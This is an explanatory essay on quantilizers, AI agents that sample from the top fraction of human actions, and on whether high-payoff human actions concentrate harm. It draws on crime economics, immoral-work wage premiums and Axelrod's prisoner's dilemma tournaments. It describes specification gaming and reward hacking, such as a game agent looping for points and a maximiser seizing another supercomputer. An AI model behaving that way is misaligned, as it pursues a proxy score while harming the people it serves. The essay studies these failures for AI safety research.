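# Whether the highest-payoff human actions are disproportionately harmful ones

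## Quantilizers, the 1/q bound and how to measure where harm falls

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI agent that picks at random from the better actions a person might take, instead of picking the single best one it can find. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, introduced the idea in 2015 and published it in 2016 as *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. Quantilizers are appealing because they guarantee a limit on expected harm. An agent that draws from the top tenth of human actions has at most ten times the expected harm of the people whose behaviour it draws on, and one that draws from the top hundredth has at most a hundred times.

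The agent would do a hundred times as much harm as people do only if all the harm people do came from the top hundredth of their actions, ranked by payoff. If harm were equally common at every level of payoff, the agent would do no more of it than people do. Nobody can say how risky a quantilizer would be in practice without some idea of whether the human actions that achieve the most also do a disproportionate share of the harm.

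### Why not take the best action?

The usual model of an ideal agent is a maximiser, which takes whichever available action has the highest expected score. This can cause harm when the score leaves out something that matters. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent whose only task is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, an introduction for beginners, gives the example of calculating as many digits of pi as possible within a year. A person given this task will do something reasonable, but a maximiser might work out that it could get more digits by taking over another supercomputer.

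Small versions of this have already happened. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners and got its best score by driving in a small circle over one boost, never finishing the race. Simulated creatures selected for speed evolved large legs and fell over.

A score can be a good guide in general and still fail in this way. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, connects the failure with Goodhart's law, Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The mildest form requires no trickery. Height does correlate with basketball ability, but a coach who drafts players on height alone will get a team that plays worse than the general trend predicts.

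One alternative to maximising a score is to have the machine imitate people, which is fairly safe but makes it no more useful than they are. Another is to have it stop at "good enough", which economists call satisficing. The standard objection is that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work, since a maximiser will certainly clear any reasonable threshold. Quantilization is a more exact form of satisficing, which MIRI describes as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The agent uses the score to find useful actions and the record of what people do to avoid bizarre ones. For example, a plan to reduce cancer deaths by raising the rate of some other terminal illness might score highly, but people hardly ever adopt such a plan, so a quantilizer will hardly ever draw it. The same applies to the plan of handing everything over to a maximiser.

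### The definition

A quantilizer is an agent that picks an action from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by score. The base distribution is a probability distribution over actions. Here it represents what people would do in the situation, so common actions have a high probability and strange ones a low probability. The score is the number by which the system's designer ranks the actions. It may not match the payoff, which is what the person who acts gains.

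D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer finds the threshold score that at most a fraction q of the base distribution exceeds; *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the cut-off in the same way. Every action above the threshold gets Q(a) = D(a)/q, and every action below it gets zero. The remaining probability goes to the actions exactly at the threshold. With ten equally likely actions and q = 25%, the best two get 0.1/0.25 = 40% each and the third gets the last 20%.

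With q = 1, the agent imitates people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions people might conceivably take.

A quantilizer can be built with ordinary methods. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* points out that one could train a language model to imitate people, sample many actions from it, score them with a second model and keep only those above the chosen percentile. Taking the best of N samples is simpler and closely approximates this.

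### The 1/q bound

Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the score doesn't include. This harm is never negative, and the proof doesn't require knowing its value.

The proof has two steps. By construction, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action: those above the threshold get exactly D(a)/q, those at the threshold get that or less, and the rest get nothing. No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was among people. Now multiply each side by the cost and add up over all actions:

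Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost and the sum on the right is the base distribution's, so the first is at most 1/q times the second.

The second step depends on cost never being negative. If some low-scoring actions carried hidden benefits, a quantilizer could stop taking them and lose those benefits on top of any harm it did. Carey shows that if the hidden effects of human actions average out to a loss of at most k, and no single action has a hidden benefit greater than b, then the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most k/q + b(1 − q)/q. With k = 1 and q = 10%, that limit is 10 if hidden benefits are impossible and 19 if they can be as large as 1. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, there is no guarantee. MIRI reports that Taylor saw a related weakness, which is that ordinary quantilizers do badly where everyday actions tend to turn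 out either very good or very bad.

The bound also covers only one decision. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 1/8 makes two separate choices. A given pair of actions can become 8 × 8 = 64 times likelier, so if only certain pairs cause harm, the expected harm can rise 64-fold. Quantilizing once over plans that combine both choices limits the increase to eightfold, but lowers the score somewhat.

### Why the bound allows for the worst

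A factor of 1/q may look needlessly gloomy. It follows from how little the designer is supposed to know.

Suppose a designer knows only that the cost is never negative and that its average under human behaviour is tolerable. The designer wants an agent whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the human average, whatever the cost turns out to be. Any such agent must respect the cap on every action. If an agent breaks the cap by taking some action a* with probability greater than D(a*)/q, the guarantee fails when a* is the only harmful action and has cost 1/D(a*). People's expected cost is then exactly 1, while the agent's is its probability of taking a* divided by D(a*), which is more than 1/q.

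A quantilizer puts as much probability as the cap allows on the highest-scoring action, then on the next highest, and so on until the probability runs out. No other policy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score.

This argument also explains why a quantilizer chooses its action at random. An agent that always took the action at the 95th percentile, which is good but not extreme, could still cause enormous hidden harm. If there are very many possible actions, people take any one of them very rarely, so its harm would hardly show in the human average. Carey notes that agents that maximise a weighted sum of score and similarity to humans have the same problem, since they too can settle on one action.

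The proof therefore assumes that harm falls where it does the most damage. In practice it may fall elsewhere, as *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows. The paper studies agents that can move between states, a few of which show a false, inflated reward. An agent that seeks the highest displayed reward may lose nearly everything, because that reward may be false. An agent that picks at random among all states with displayed rewards above a threshold does far better. If at most 0.1% of states show a false reward and high rewards are plentiful enough, its long-run average loss is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

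But the paper adds that randomising would achieve nothing if the false states were distributed at random. It compares this to Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on shuffled lists and slow on lists in certain orders. Programmers who cannot rule out those orders shuffle the list first, but this would waste time if they knew that every list arrived shuffled. In the same way, a quantilizer's caution is worthwhile only to the extent that harm and high scores are correlated.

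Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the worst-case assumption with a milder one, that the true value of actions has a known correlation r with the score across the behaviour of a reference policy, which serves as the base distribution. They then train an agent to do well under the least favourable true value that fits this correlation. In five test environments, their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy.

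One might hope that a decent correlation would settle the matter for quantilizers too. It goes less far than one would think. The formula of Liu and colleagues gives a guaranteed improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of true value, of

r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

where m is the agent's average score in standard deviations above the human mean, and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference. For a quantilizer without ties at the threshold, χ² is 1/q − 1. Put in q = 1% and scores that follow a bell curve, which makes m about 2.67 and χ² equal to 99. The correlation then has to exceed roughly 0.96 before the formula guarantees any improvement at all. At a correlation of 0.9, which most social scientists would be delighted with, the average action in the top 1% could still be 1.8 standard deviations worse than the average human action.

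A correlation describes the whole range of behaviour, and the top 1% contributes little to it, so learning what happens there requires examining the top 1% separately.

### The exact figure

This calls for a measure of how much harm the top contains. Let the harm share S(q) be the share of the base distribution's total expected cost that comes from its top-scoring fraction q:

S(q) = (expected cost from the top fraction q) ÷ (expected cost from all actions)

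Where several actions tie at the threshold, they count in proportion to how much of their probability the quantilizer uses.

The quantilizer multiplies the probability of everything in the top fraction by 1/q and drops the rest. Its expected cost is therefore the top fraction's contribution to the base distribution's expected cost, divided by q. This is exactly S(q)/q times the base distribution's expected cost. The factor S(q)/q is the concentration ratio, R(q).

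Since S(q) is a share, it cannot exceed 1, so R(q) cannot exceed 1/q, which is Taylor's bound. R(q) equals 1/q only when S(q) = 1, meaning the top fraction contains all the harm. If harm is unrelated to score, the top 1% of actions holds 1% of the harm and R(q) is 1. If the harmful actions are mostly blunders that score badly, R(q) is below 1 and a quantilizer is safer than the people it imitates.

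Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely actions, of which 1,000 are harmful, all to the same degree. Let q be 1%, so the quantilizer picks from the top 1,000. The table shows the outcome for three ways the harmful actions might be distributed across the payoff ranking.

| Harmful actions in the top 1,000 | Harm share S(1%) | Concentration ratio R(1%) | Chance that the quantilizer does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
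| 10 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 5% | 5 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 100% |

In every row, a person drawn from this population does harm 1% of the time and the 1/q bound is 100. In the middle row, the top actions are five times as harmful as the average, which anyone studying these people would call a strong effect, yet the bound still overstates the quantilizer's expected harm by a factor of twenty. The bottom row holds only if all of the top 1,000 actions are harmful.

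### A second ceiling: how common harm is

The bottom row was possible only because the harmful actions were few enough to fit into the top 1,000. If 10,000 of the 100,000 actions were harmful, the top 1,000 could contain at most a tenth of them. S(1%) would then be at most 10% and R(1%) at most 10, well below the bound of 100.

The general rule is short. Let the base rate p be the fraction of all actions in the base distribution that are harmful, and treat harm as a yes-or-no matter. R(q) is then the rate of harm in the top fraction divided by p. A rate cannot exceed 100%, so R(q) cannot exceed 1/p. It cannot exceed 1/q either, so the ceiling is whichever of the two is smaller. Where half of all people cut a certain corner, a quantilizer can at worst double the rate of corner-cutting, however small its q. (The 1/p ceiling applies to the frequency of harm. If harms differ greatly in size,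 a few enormous ones can push the ratio for total cost above it.)

Statisticians in marketing have long called this ratio "lift". They use it to evaluate models that rank a company's customers by how likely they are to be targets, meaning people who will buy something or leave. *Estimating Campaign Benefits and Modeling Lift* (Piatetsky-Shapiro and Masand, 1999) defines lift as the share of all targets found in the top fraction of the list, divided by that fraction. In one data-mining contest, the top 10% of a winning list held 34.6% of the targets, a lift of 3.46.

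A raw ratio can mislead because its highest possible value varies. *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues, 2013) compares two cases that both have a lift of 1.95. The highest possible lift is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the first association is near-perfect, at 0.975 of its maximum, and the second is modest, at 0.195. The same caution applies to harm. If a fifth of people misbehave overall, a ratio of 5 means that everyone at the top does. If one in a hundred misbehaves, the same ratio means that 5% of those at the top do.

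The marketing data also give a rough idea of how hard it is to reach large ratios. Piatetsky-Shapiro and Masand looked at 26 commercial problems and measured the lift in the top-scoring fraction p of customers, where p is the share of customers who are targets. A perfect model would reach a lift of 1/p. Good models usually reached about the square root of that, give or take 20%. Where targets made up between 1.1% and 1.6% of customers, the lifts ran from about 8 to 12, against possible values of 60 to 90. These models were built to find the targets, so a score built for some other purpose would be unlikely to pick out harmful actions better than that by accident.

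One large exception to this rule matters a good deal for human wrongdoing. The paper reports some lifts far above the rule, often caused by a "leaker", a piece of data that depends directly on the behaviour the model is meant to predict. For example, a missed insurance payment predicts a missed mortgage payment very well if both are on the same bill. A score can leak in the same way. If the score is an exam mark and the harmful action is copying the answer key, the copying produces the score, and cheats may well fill the top of the list. If the score is a broader measure of success, to which cheating adds a little and talent and luck add a lot, there is no such direct link, and I expect ratios much nearer to the marketing range, or below it.

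### What a known ratio would be good for

Suppose a designer will accept at most five times the human level of harm. If the designer knows only the 1/q bound, q must be at least 20%, so the agent has to draw from the top 20,000 of the 100,000 actions. If the designer also knows that the middle row of the table holds, q can be 1% with the same fivefold expected harm. If scores follow a bell curve, lowering q from 20% to 1% raises the agent's average score from 1.4 to about 2.7 standard deviations above the human mean.

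Knowing S(1%) also gives a weaker limit on harm at smaller values of q, because the top 0.1% cannot contain more harm than the top 1% that includes it. If S(1%) is 5%, then S(0.1%) is at most 5% and R(0.1%) is at most 50, whereas the bound alone would allow 1,000. The ratio reaches 50 only if all 50 harmful actions are among the top 100. The designer would then do better to skip those 100 and draw from the 900 below them, which are all harmless. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* suggested a similar approach, drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile, and another replied that there would probably be bad actions in that band too. The second commenter has the stronger argument if the designer doesn't know where harm falls, because skipping the top then lowers the score without improving the guarantee.

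If the ratio were close to 1/q, the designer would have to raise q, find a better score, or screen out the harmful actions first.

A measured ratio cannot fully replace the bound. The ratio holds for one kind of harm in one population, whereas the bound also covers harms that nobody thought to count. Measuring the ratio also takes a lot of data. In a sample of 1,000 actions, the top 1% is ten actions. With a 1% base rate of harm, the expected number of harmful actions among those ten is 0.1 if the ratio is 1 and 0.5 if it is 5, so in either case most samples would have no harmful actions in the top 1%.

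### Common, profitable, or at the top

The base rate of harm sets a ceiling on R(q), as shown above, but doesn't determine where below that ceiling the ratio lies. The base rate was 1% in all three rows of the table.

The average payoff of harmful actions can mislead about how much harm a quantilizer would do, even when payoff and score are the same thing. Take the 1,000 harmful actions again, and suppose the scores of the 99,000 harmless ones are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a mean of 50. If 900 of the harmful actions fail and score 0 while the other 100 succeed and score 100, the harmful actions average only 10. But those 100 successes are all in the top 1,000, so S(1%) is 10% and the quantilizer does ten times as much harm as people do. If all 1,000 harmful actions instead score exactly 60, they average more than the harmless ones, but none of them is in the top 1%, so R(1%) is zero.

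The ratio R(q) depends only on the share of harm that comes from the highest-payoff actions. A study that compares the average earnings of thieves and clerks can't determine R(q), whichever group earns more, without data on who earns the most.

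## The view that harmful acts crowd the top of the ranking

One common view is that this share is large: the actions that earn people the most very often hurt somebody, and R(q) is close to its ceiling. The four main arguments for this view differ a good deal in how much they prove. In the examples below, payoff equals score, and every harmful act does the same amount of harm.

### The best option when nothing is off limits

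A person willing to do harm can do everything a scrupulous person can do, and some other things too. Dropping a constraint adds options without removing any, so it can raise the best attainable payoff but never lower it.

This is true by logic, so no evidence could count against it. It also matters in practice if nearly every honest plan has a slightly more profitable dishonest version. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) presume in *An Unethical Optimization Principle* that this is generally so. For example, a restaurant that has already found the best site and menu can still increase its profit by underpaying its waiters. If they are right, the most profitable option is always a harmful one.

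But a quantilizer draws from the actions people take, and the argument doesn't establish how often people's top actions are harmful. Suppose every honest plan has a dishonest version whose payoff is a tenth of a standard deviation higher, payoffs follow a bell curve, and people choose the dishonest version 1% of the time. The best option is then always harmful, but only about 1.3% of the actions in the top 1% are harmful, so R(1%) is about 1.3.

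Beale and colleagues ran simulations that show the same gap. They imagined an AI system that searches a large set of business strategies for the one with the highest apparent return. Some strategies are unethical, which in their terms means that regulators or customers may later impose a penalty that the apparent return leaves out. Each simulation had 10,000 strategies, of which 1,000 were unethical, and they ran 10,000 simulations for each setting. They recorded how often the best strategy was unethical and also how many of the top 200 were. The top 200 are the top 2%, so dividing their rate by the base rate of 10% gives R(2%). These are the results when returns follow a bell curve:

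| Advantage of unethical strategies | Best strategy is unethical | Unethical share of the top 200 | R(2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 10.0% | 1.0 |
| Average return higher by half a standard deviation | 41.4% | 25.7% | 2.6 |
| Returns spread 20% wider | 54.0% | 20.0% | 2.0 |
| Both | 86.8% | 38.6% | 3.9 |

When unethical strategies have no advantage in payoff, an AI that is free to choose them picks one about a tenth of the time, because about a tenth of all strategies are unethical. When their payoffs have both a higher average and a wider spread, the AI nearly always picks one, but most of the top 200 strategies are still ethical. A wider spread does more than a higher average to make the very best strategy unethical, but less to increase the number of unethical strategies in the top 200. The argument that the best option is likely to be unethical therefore matters most for quantilizers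 with a tiny q, which behave much like maximisers anyway.

### Only a large gain is worth the risk

A better argument starts from the reasons people have for obeying rules. Becker (1974) treated crime as an ordinary economic choice in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. In his account, people commit an offence if they expect it to leave them better off than other uses of their time and resources would. He held that criminals have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits.

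For someone who is indifferent to risk, an offence is worth Y − πf, where Y is the gain, π is the chance of conviction and the punishment is as bad as losing f. Becker's model also includes a person's willingness to break the law, which can stand for moral discomfort. If the punishment is as bad as losing 20, the chance of conviction is 10% and the discomfort is as bad as losing 1, the gain has to exceed a hurdle of 2 + 1 = 3 before the person will act. People pass up violations that bring in less than the hurdle, so the violations that occur are high-gain ones.

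Suppose people come across 1,000 lawful and 1,000 unlawful opportunities. The gains from both kinds follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so small gains are common and large ones are rare. People take every lawful opportunity, but they take an unlawful one only if it gains them more than 3. About 5% of opportunities are that good, so people take 1,000 lawful ones and about 50 unlawful ones, and 4.7% of their acts are harmful.

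About 50 of the lawful acts also gain more than 3. Together with the 50 harmful ones, they make up the top 9.5% of acts by gross payoff, which is the gain before subtracting punishment and discomfort. All the harm is in that top 9.5%, so S(9.5%) is 1 and R(9.5%) is 10.5, the highest value the 1/q bound allows.

As q shrinks further, the bound keeps rising but the ratio stays the same. Half of the acts above the hurdle are harmful no matter how high they rank, so R(1%) is also 10.5, against a bound of 100. This gap is not reassuring, because a quantilizer with q = 1% would still do harm half the time.

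Evidence suggests that thieves respond to the size of the gain. Hjalmarsson, Machin and Pinotti (2024), in *Crime and the Labor Market*, review several studies of theft and prices. In one, Draca and colleagues matched London police records to the shop prices of 44 kinds of goods and found that a 10% rise in price went with 3% to 4% more thefts. For metals, jewellery and fuel, where they could use world prices to isolate the effect, the same price rise mostly increased thefts by more than 10%. Another study found that burglaries of British households of South Asian origin, which often keep gold jewellery at home, rose with the price of gold.

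These responses fit the hurdle model, but they suggest a low hurdle. In the exponential example, a 1% rise in the average gain increases violations by about 3%, because the hurdle is three times the average gain. A response of 0.3% to 0.4% would imply a hurdle of only about a third of the average gain. R(q) could then be no higher than about 1.4, even if unlawful opportunities were rare. With a response of 1%, as for metals, the limit would be about 2.7. This calculation is rough, since thieves can't sell goods at the shop price and real gains need not be exponential. Still, it shows that people can respond to gains as Becker expected even when harmful acts are much less concentrated at the top than in the example.

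The example also gives everyone the same hurdle. Suppose instead that a tenth of people have no scruples and no fear of punishment, and take every unlawful opportunity they meet. They then commit 69% of all violations, most of them petty. Harmful acts are no rarer at the top than before, but they are now so much more common lower down that R(1%) falls from 10.5 to 4.0. Poverty could have a similar effect, since someone who can't afford groceries may well steal something cheap. MacLeod and Rivera (2024), in *Positive Incentives*, add a basic need for consumption to Becker's model and find that people's response to deterrence varies considerably with context.

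The most serious objection is that the ranking uses gross payoff, which ignores the hurdle that the person who acts has to bear. If we subtract 3 from the gain of each harmful act in the original example to get its net payoff, the pattern disappears. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the excess over 3 among gains above 3 has the same distribution as gains in general. The harmful acts therefore have the same distribution of net payoffs as the lawful ones, so they are spread evenly through the ranking and R(q) is 1 at every q. The same 1,050 acts give a ratio of 10.5 when ranked by gross payoff.

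An exact 1 is specific to the exponential case. The mean excess is the average amount by which gains above a threshold exceed it. According to *Consistency bands for the mean excess function* (2015), it stays constant for an exponential distribution, rises with the threshold for a heavy-tailed one and falls for a light-tailed one. If the chance of a gain above x is (1 + x/2)⁻³, which gives a heavy tail and also a mean of 1, harmful acts clear the hurdle by 2.5 on average, and R(1%) by net payoff is about 5.3. If gains follow the right half of a bell curve with a mean of 1, harmful acts clear the hurdle by only 0.4 on average, and practically none of them reach the top 1%.

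So the hurdle argument can still hold after the subtraction if very large gains are common enough, and Hjalmarsson and colleagues describe the rewards of crime as highly skewed. Becker doubted that crime leaves people better off at the margin. If offenders like risk, they earn less real income from their last offence than they could from safer, lawful work, and Becker read the American data on serious crimes as evidence that they do like risk.

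The objection is weaker for a machine than for a person. If a designer ranks actions by the money they bring in, the ranking leaves out guilt and prison time, so the gross figures are the relevant ones.

### Boom or bust

Harmful acts could also fill the top of the ranking even if their average payoff is low, as long as their payoffs vary more than those of other acts. Fraud might end in bankruptcy or a fortune, both of which are rare outcomes of a salaried job.

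Suppose 99% of actions are harmless, with payoffs that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% are harmful, with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 2. The typical harmful act pays less than the typical harmless one. To find R(q), first find the payoff t that a fraction q of all actions exceed:

0.99 × P(harmless payoff > t) + 0.01 × P(harmful payoff > t) = q

R(q) is then the fraction of harmful acts that pay more than t, divided by q.

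| q | Payoff threshold t | 1/q bound | R(q) | Harmful share of the top q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.29 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 2.35 | 100 | 7.7 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 3.20 | 1,000 | 32 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 4.24 | 10,000 | 89 | 89% |

The ratio is modest at q = 10%, but at q = 0.01% it is close to 100, the maximum possible with a 1% base rate. Someone who studied only the top tenth of actions would have little warning of how high the ratio gets further up. The ratio is still far below the 1/q bound in every row, and the gap widens as q shrinks.

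Beale and colleagues give a reason why harmful payoffs should vary more. If two strategies are equally good after all penalties, the unethical one must look better beforehand, because its apparent return leaves out later penalties. Since some penalties are larger than others, the apparent returns of unethical strategies also vary more. If returns follow a bell curve, any such advantage in average or spread makes the strategy with the highest apparent return almost certain to be unethical when there are enough strategies to choose from.

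Their reasoning depends on ethical and unethical strategies being equally good in the end, which they might not be. A firm may turn to fraud because its honest plans have failed, and its fraudulent returns may then be unimpressive even before the penalty.

The result in the table depends just as heavily on the assumed spread. If harmful payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, R(1%) drops from 7.7 to about 0.24, and a quantilizer is safer than the people it imitates. At a standard deviation of 1.2, R(1%) is about 0.93 and R(0.1%) is about 1.4. Changing the standard deviation can produce almost any answer, and none of these figures comes from data on real behaviour.

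The results also depend on the shape of the tails. Beale and colleagues repeated their simulations with a distribution that has somewhat fatter tails than a bell curve. When unethical strategies had a higher average and a wider spread, the best strategy was unethical 50.1% of the time, compared with 86.8% under the bell curve. The unethical share of the top 200 fell less, from 38.6% to 32.1%.

Suppose returns follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as x to the power −ν. Spreading the unethical returns wider by a factor of 1 + γ then multiplies the odds that the best strategy is unethical by at most (1 + γ)^ν, however many strategies there are. With ν = 7, this limit is about 1.4 for a spread 5% wider and about 17 for a spread 50% wider. If 1% of strategies are unethical, multiplying the odds by 17 gives a chance of about 15% that the best one is unethical. In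 that case R(q) levels off near 15, and reducing q further does not raise it.

Those calculations use the same type of tail for both groups. If one group has a fatter tail, it will account for nearly all of the payoffs far enough up the ranking, even if its average is lower. That group could just as well be honest workers. For example, founding a company that changes an industry may have a fatter tail than robbing shops, in which case almost none of the very highest payoffs would come from robbery.

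### Extra pay for immoral work

The last argument is that if people dislike doing harm, employers must pay them more to do it. In 1776, Adam Smith similarly attributed the "exorbitant rewards" of actors and opera singers to the low repute of their trade.

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) built and tested a simple model of this idea in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*. In the model, a worker takes a job if the wage, minus the effort and the worker's moral aversion to the job, is at least as good as the alternative. Moral aversion is a hurdle here, as the risk of punishment is in Becker's model. The model predicts that immoral work will pay more and that the people who mind it least will end up doing it.

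They first looked at pay across Switzerland. They chose 20 industries, including tobacco, weapons and gambling, and asked 177 students to rate how immoral each was. They then compared the ratings with wages in the Swiss labour force survey from 2010 to 2016, allowing for differences in workers, jobs and industries. An industry that students rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8% more. Because they had picked those industries themselves, they also had assistants who did not know the study's purpose list 50 industries, some of which were on the first list. For the second list, the premium was 7.4% with ratings from a new group of students and 9.1% with ratings from a broadly representative sample of 303 people.

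Industries differ in many ways that a survey doesn't record, so they also ran two laboratory experiments. In the first, 240 participants competed in groups of six for jobs advising a "client" outside the laboratory, who had to choose one of ten options. Nine options paid the client and added a child's malaria treatment to a UNICEF donation, while the tenth paid the client nothing and took a treatment away. In the neutral markets, the job was to recommend a particular good option. In the immoral markets, it was to recommend the bad one and assure the client in writing that it would save the most children. Both jobs took the same effort, but the immoral one paid 2.58 Swiss francs more per round than the neutral one, whose wage settled near 2.90. The gap grew over the 15 rounds, although everyone could see what the others were earning.

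An earlier dice game had shown which participants would lie for money at someone else's expense. In the immoral markets, the liars asked for work 91% of the time and the others 62%. The liars were also 27 percentage points more likely to get it. In the neutral markets there was no such difference.

Participants in the first experiment might have refused the work to prevent harm. The second experiment, with 354 participants, removed that motive. Computer workers filled any job that no person wanted, so refusing did not prevent the harm. A person who took the job could give up some pay to reduce it. The immoral job involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which lobbies against gun control. It still paid about half a franc more than moral or neutral work. In the last five rounds, its average wage was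 0.95 francs, nearly twice the 0.50 that purely selfish workers would have accepted.

Other research supports the same conclusion. In *How malleable is the aversion to stigmatized work?*, a laboratory experiment by Schneider, Schonger and Schurtenberger (2025), people asked for substantially more money to help market tobacco than to do a similar job without the stigma. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2020) found in *The Sustainability Wage Gap* that more sustainable firms pay less, which fits the idea that some workers will give up money for work they approve of.

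One objection is that the premium only compensates for the drawbacks of the work. Bayes Business School's *The Compensation Premium in the "Sin Industries" of Tobacco, Alcohol and Gambling* describes a loss of social status for which executives may want compensation. If the extra pay only makes up for the stigma and the bad conscience, immoral work has a higher gross payoff than other work but the same net payoff.

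That is correct for the worker who only just accepts the job. But everyone in a market gets the same wage, including people who hardly mind the work, and for them most of the premium is profit. Schneider, Brun and Weber report that the less scrupulous participants ended up better off in the immoral markets, especially when the people around them were more scrupulous, because those people's reluctance kept the wage up.

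Another weakness is that the premium depends on what people think of a job, which may have little to do with the harm it does. Smith's opera singers, for example, hurt nobody. Schneider, Brun and Weber themselves note that someone in an industry with a bad reputation does not necessarily do harm, and may even make its products safer.

The premium is also small compared with the differences in pay between people. Suppose wages follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5 (a round figure chosen for illustration), and a small group of harmful jobs pays 9.1% more than the rest at every level of the distribution. R(1%) is then about 1.6, or about 2.0 if the premium is 14.8%, while its maximum possible value is 100.

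## The view that the best-paid strategies are mostly honest ones

Those four arguments all concern the payoff of a single act. But most people deal with the same employers, customers and neighbours repeatedly, and anyone they cheat can retaliate or stop dealing with them. The opposite view is that the people who do best over time are mostly honest and most harmful acts have low payoffs, in which case R(q) would be below 1.

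### Why repeated dealings reward cooperation

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so when the game is played only once, the harmful choice is always the best-paid one.

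In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds and remember what happened. Suppose one of them plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move. Let w be the chance that another round follows. An opponent who always cooperates earns 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which is 3/(1 − w). An opponent who always defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w), which is less than the cooperator earns if w is above 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5/(1 − w²), which is less than the cooperator earns if w is above 2/3. No other way of exploiting tit for tat earns more than the better of these two. So when matches last more than three rounds on average, no strategy earns more against tit for tat than always cooperating.

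### Axelrod's tournaments

That result covers only one kind of opponent. To find out what works against a mix of opponents, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to send in computer programs that would play each other. He received 14 entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and its average score decided its rank. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points per match, compared with the 600 each that two programs would get by always cooperating with each other.

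Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, at least until the last few rounds. The eight nice entries took the top eight places, with between 472 and 504 points. The best of the others scored 401. Joss, one of the others, played tit for tat but had a 10% chance of defecting after its opponent cooperated. In a match against tit for tat, two of these defections set off retaliation that led both programs to defect in every round after the 25th. Joss won that match by 241 points to 236, a very low score for both.

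The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries. Axelrod (1980) points out in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the entrants could learn from the first round. They also no longer knew when a match would end. Tit for tat won again. Of the 62 entries, 39 were nice, including 14 of the top 15 but only one of the bottom 15.

If we treat a program's average score as its payoff and defecting first as the harm, these figures give a concentration ratio. The 23 entries that weren't nice make up 37% of the field, so p is 37%. The top 15 are 24% of the field, and one of them, or 6.7%, was not nice, so R(24%) is 6.7/37, or about 0.18. Programs that defect first were therefore less than a fifth as common in the top 15 as in the whole field, and about 2.5 times as common in the bottom 15.

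The exception in the top 15 was a program called Harrington, which came eighth by exploiting weaker programs. Axelrod also simulated a long series of further tournaments in which successful programs became more common and unsuccessful ones died out. Harrington spread for about 200 generations, but then began to run out of programs to exploit and was extinct by the thousandth generation.

### Do the results hold up?

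*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports 25,000 runs of the tournament, using the original programs restored to work on modern computers. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and the same 15 programs took the top 15 places on average. *Axelrod's Round-Robin Contest in a Classroom Setting* (Yamamoto, 2024) describes a much smaller contest between strategies written by members of Yamamoto's laboratory. Tit for tat lost, but the nice strategies did as well as they had for Axelrod.

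Knight and colleagues also recorded how often each program defected for any reason, including retaliation. This is a harsher test, since even tit for tat defected in 8% of its moves. They then changed the conditions, first by reversing 1% of moves at random, to represent accidents, and then by adding 209 newer strategies to the field. Dividing the top group's rate of defection by the overall rate gives R(q) in each case:

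| Tournament | Top group | Defections in top group | Defections overall | R(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original field | Top 15 of 63 | 10% | 25% | 0.41 |
| Original field with accidents | Winner only | 39% | 35% | 1.1 |
| Enlarged field | Top 16 of 272 | 25% | 37% | 0.67 |

The ratio is lowest under Axelrod's own conditions. Knight and colleagues think his field was unusually favorable to tit for tat, because many entrants had read about its first victory and wrote programs that would cooperate with it. In the enlarged field, 11 of the top 16 were strategies researchers had trained by computer. These cooperated with strong opponents but appeared to exploit weak ones.

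A larger study, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), found a similar result in matches of fixed length without accidental moves. It covered about 45,600 tournaments, each with a random selection from 195 strategies. In those matches, strategies that cooperated more tended to finish higher, with a rank correlation of 0.32. When up to 10% of moves went wrong by accident, more cooperative strategies tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.30. When matches could also end at any moment, the correlation was about −0.60.

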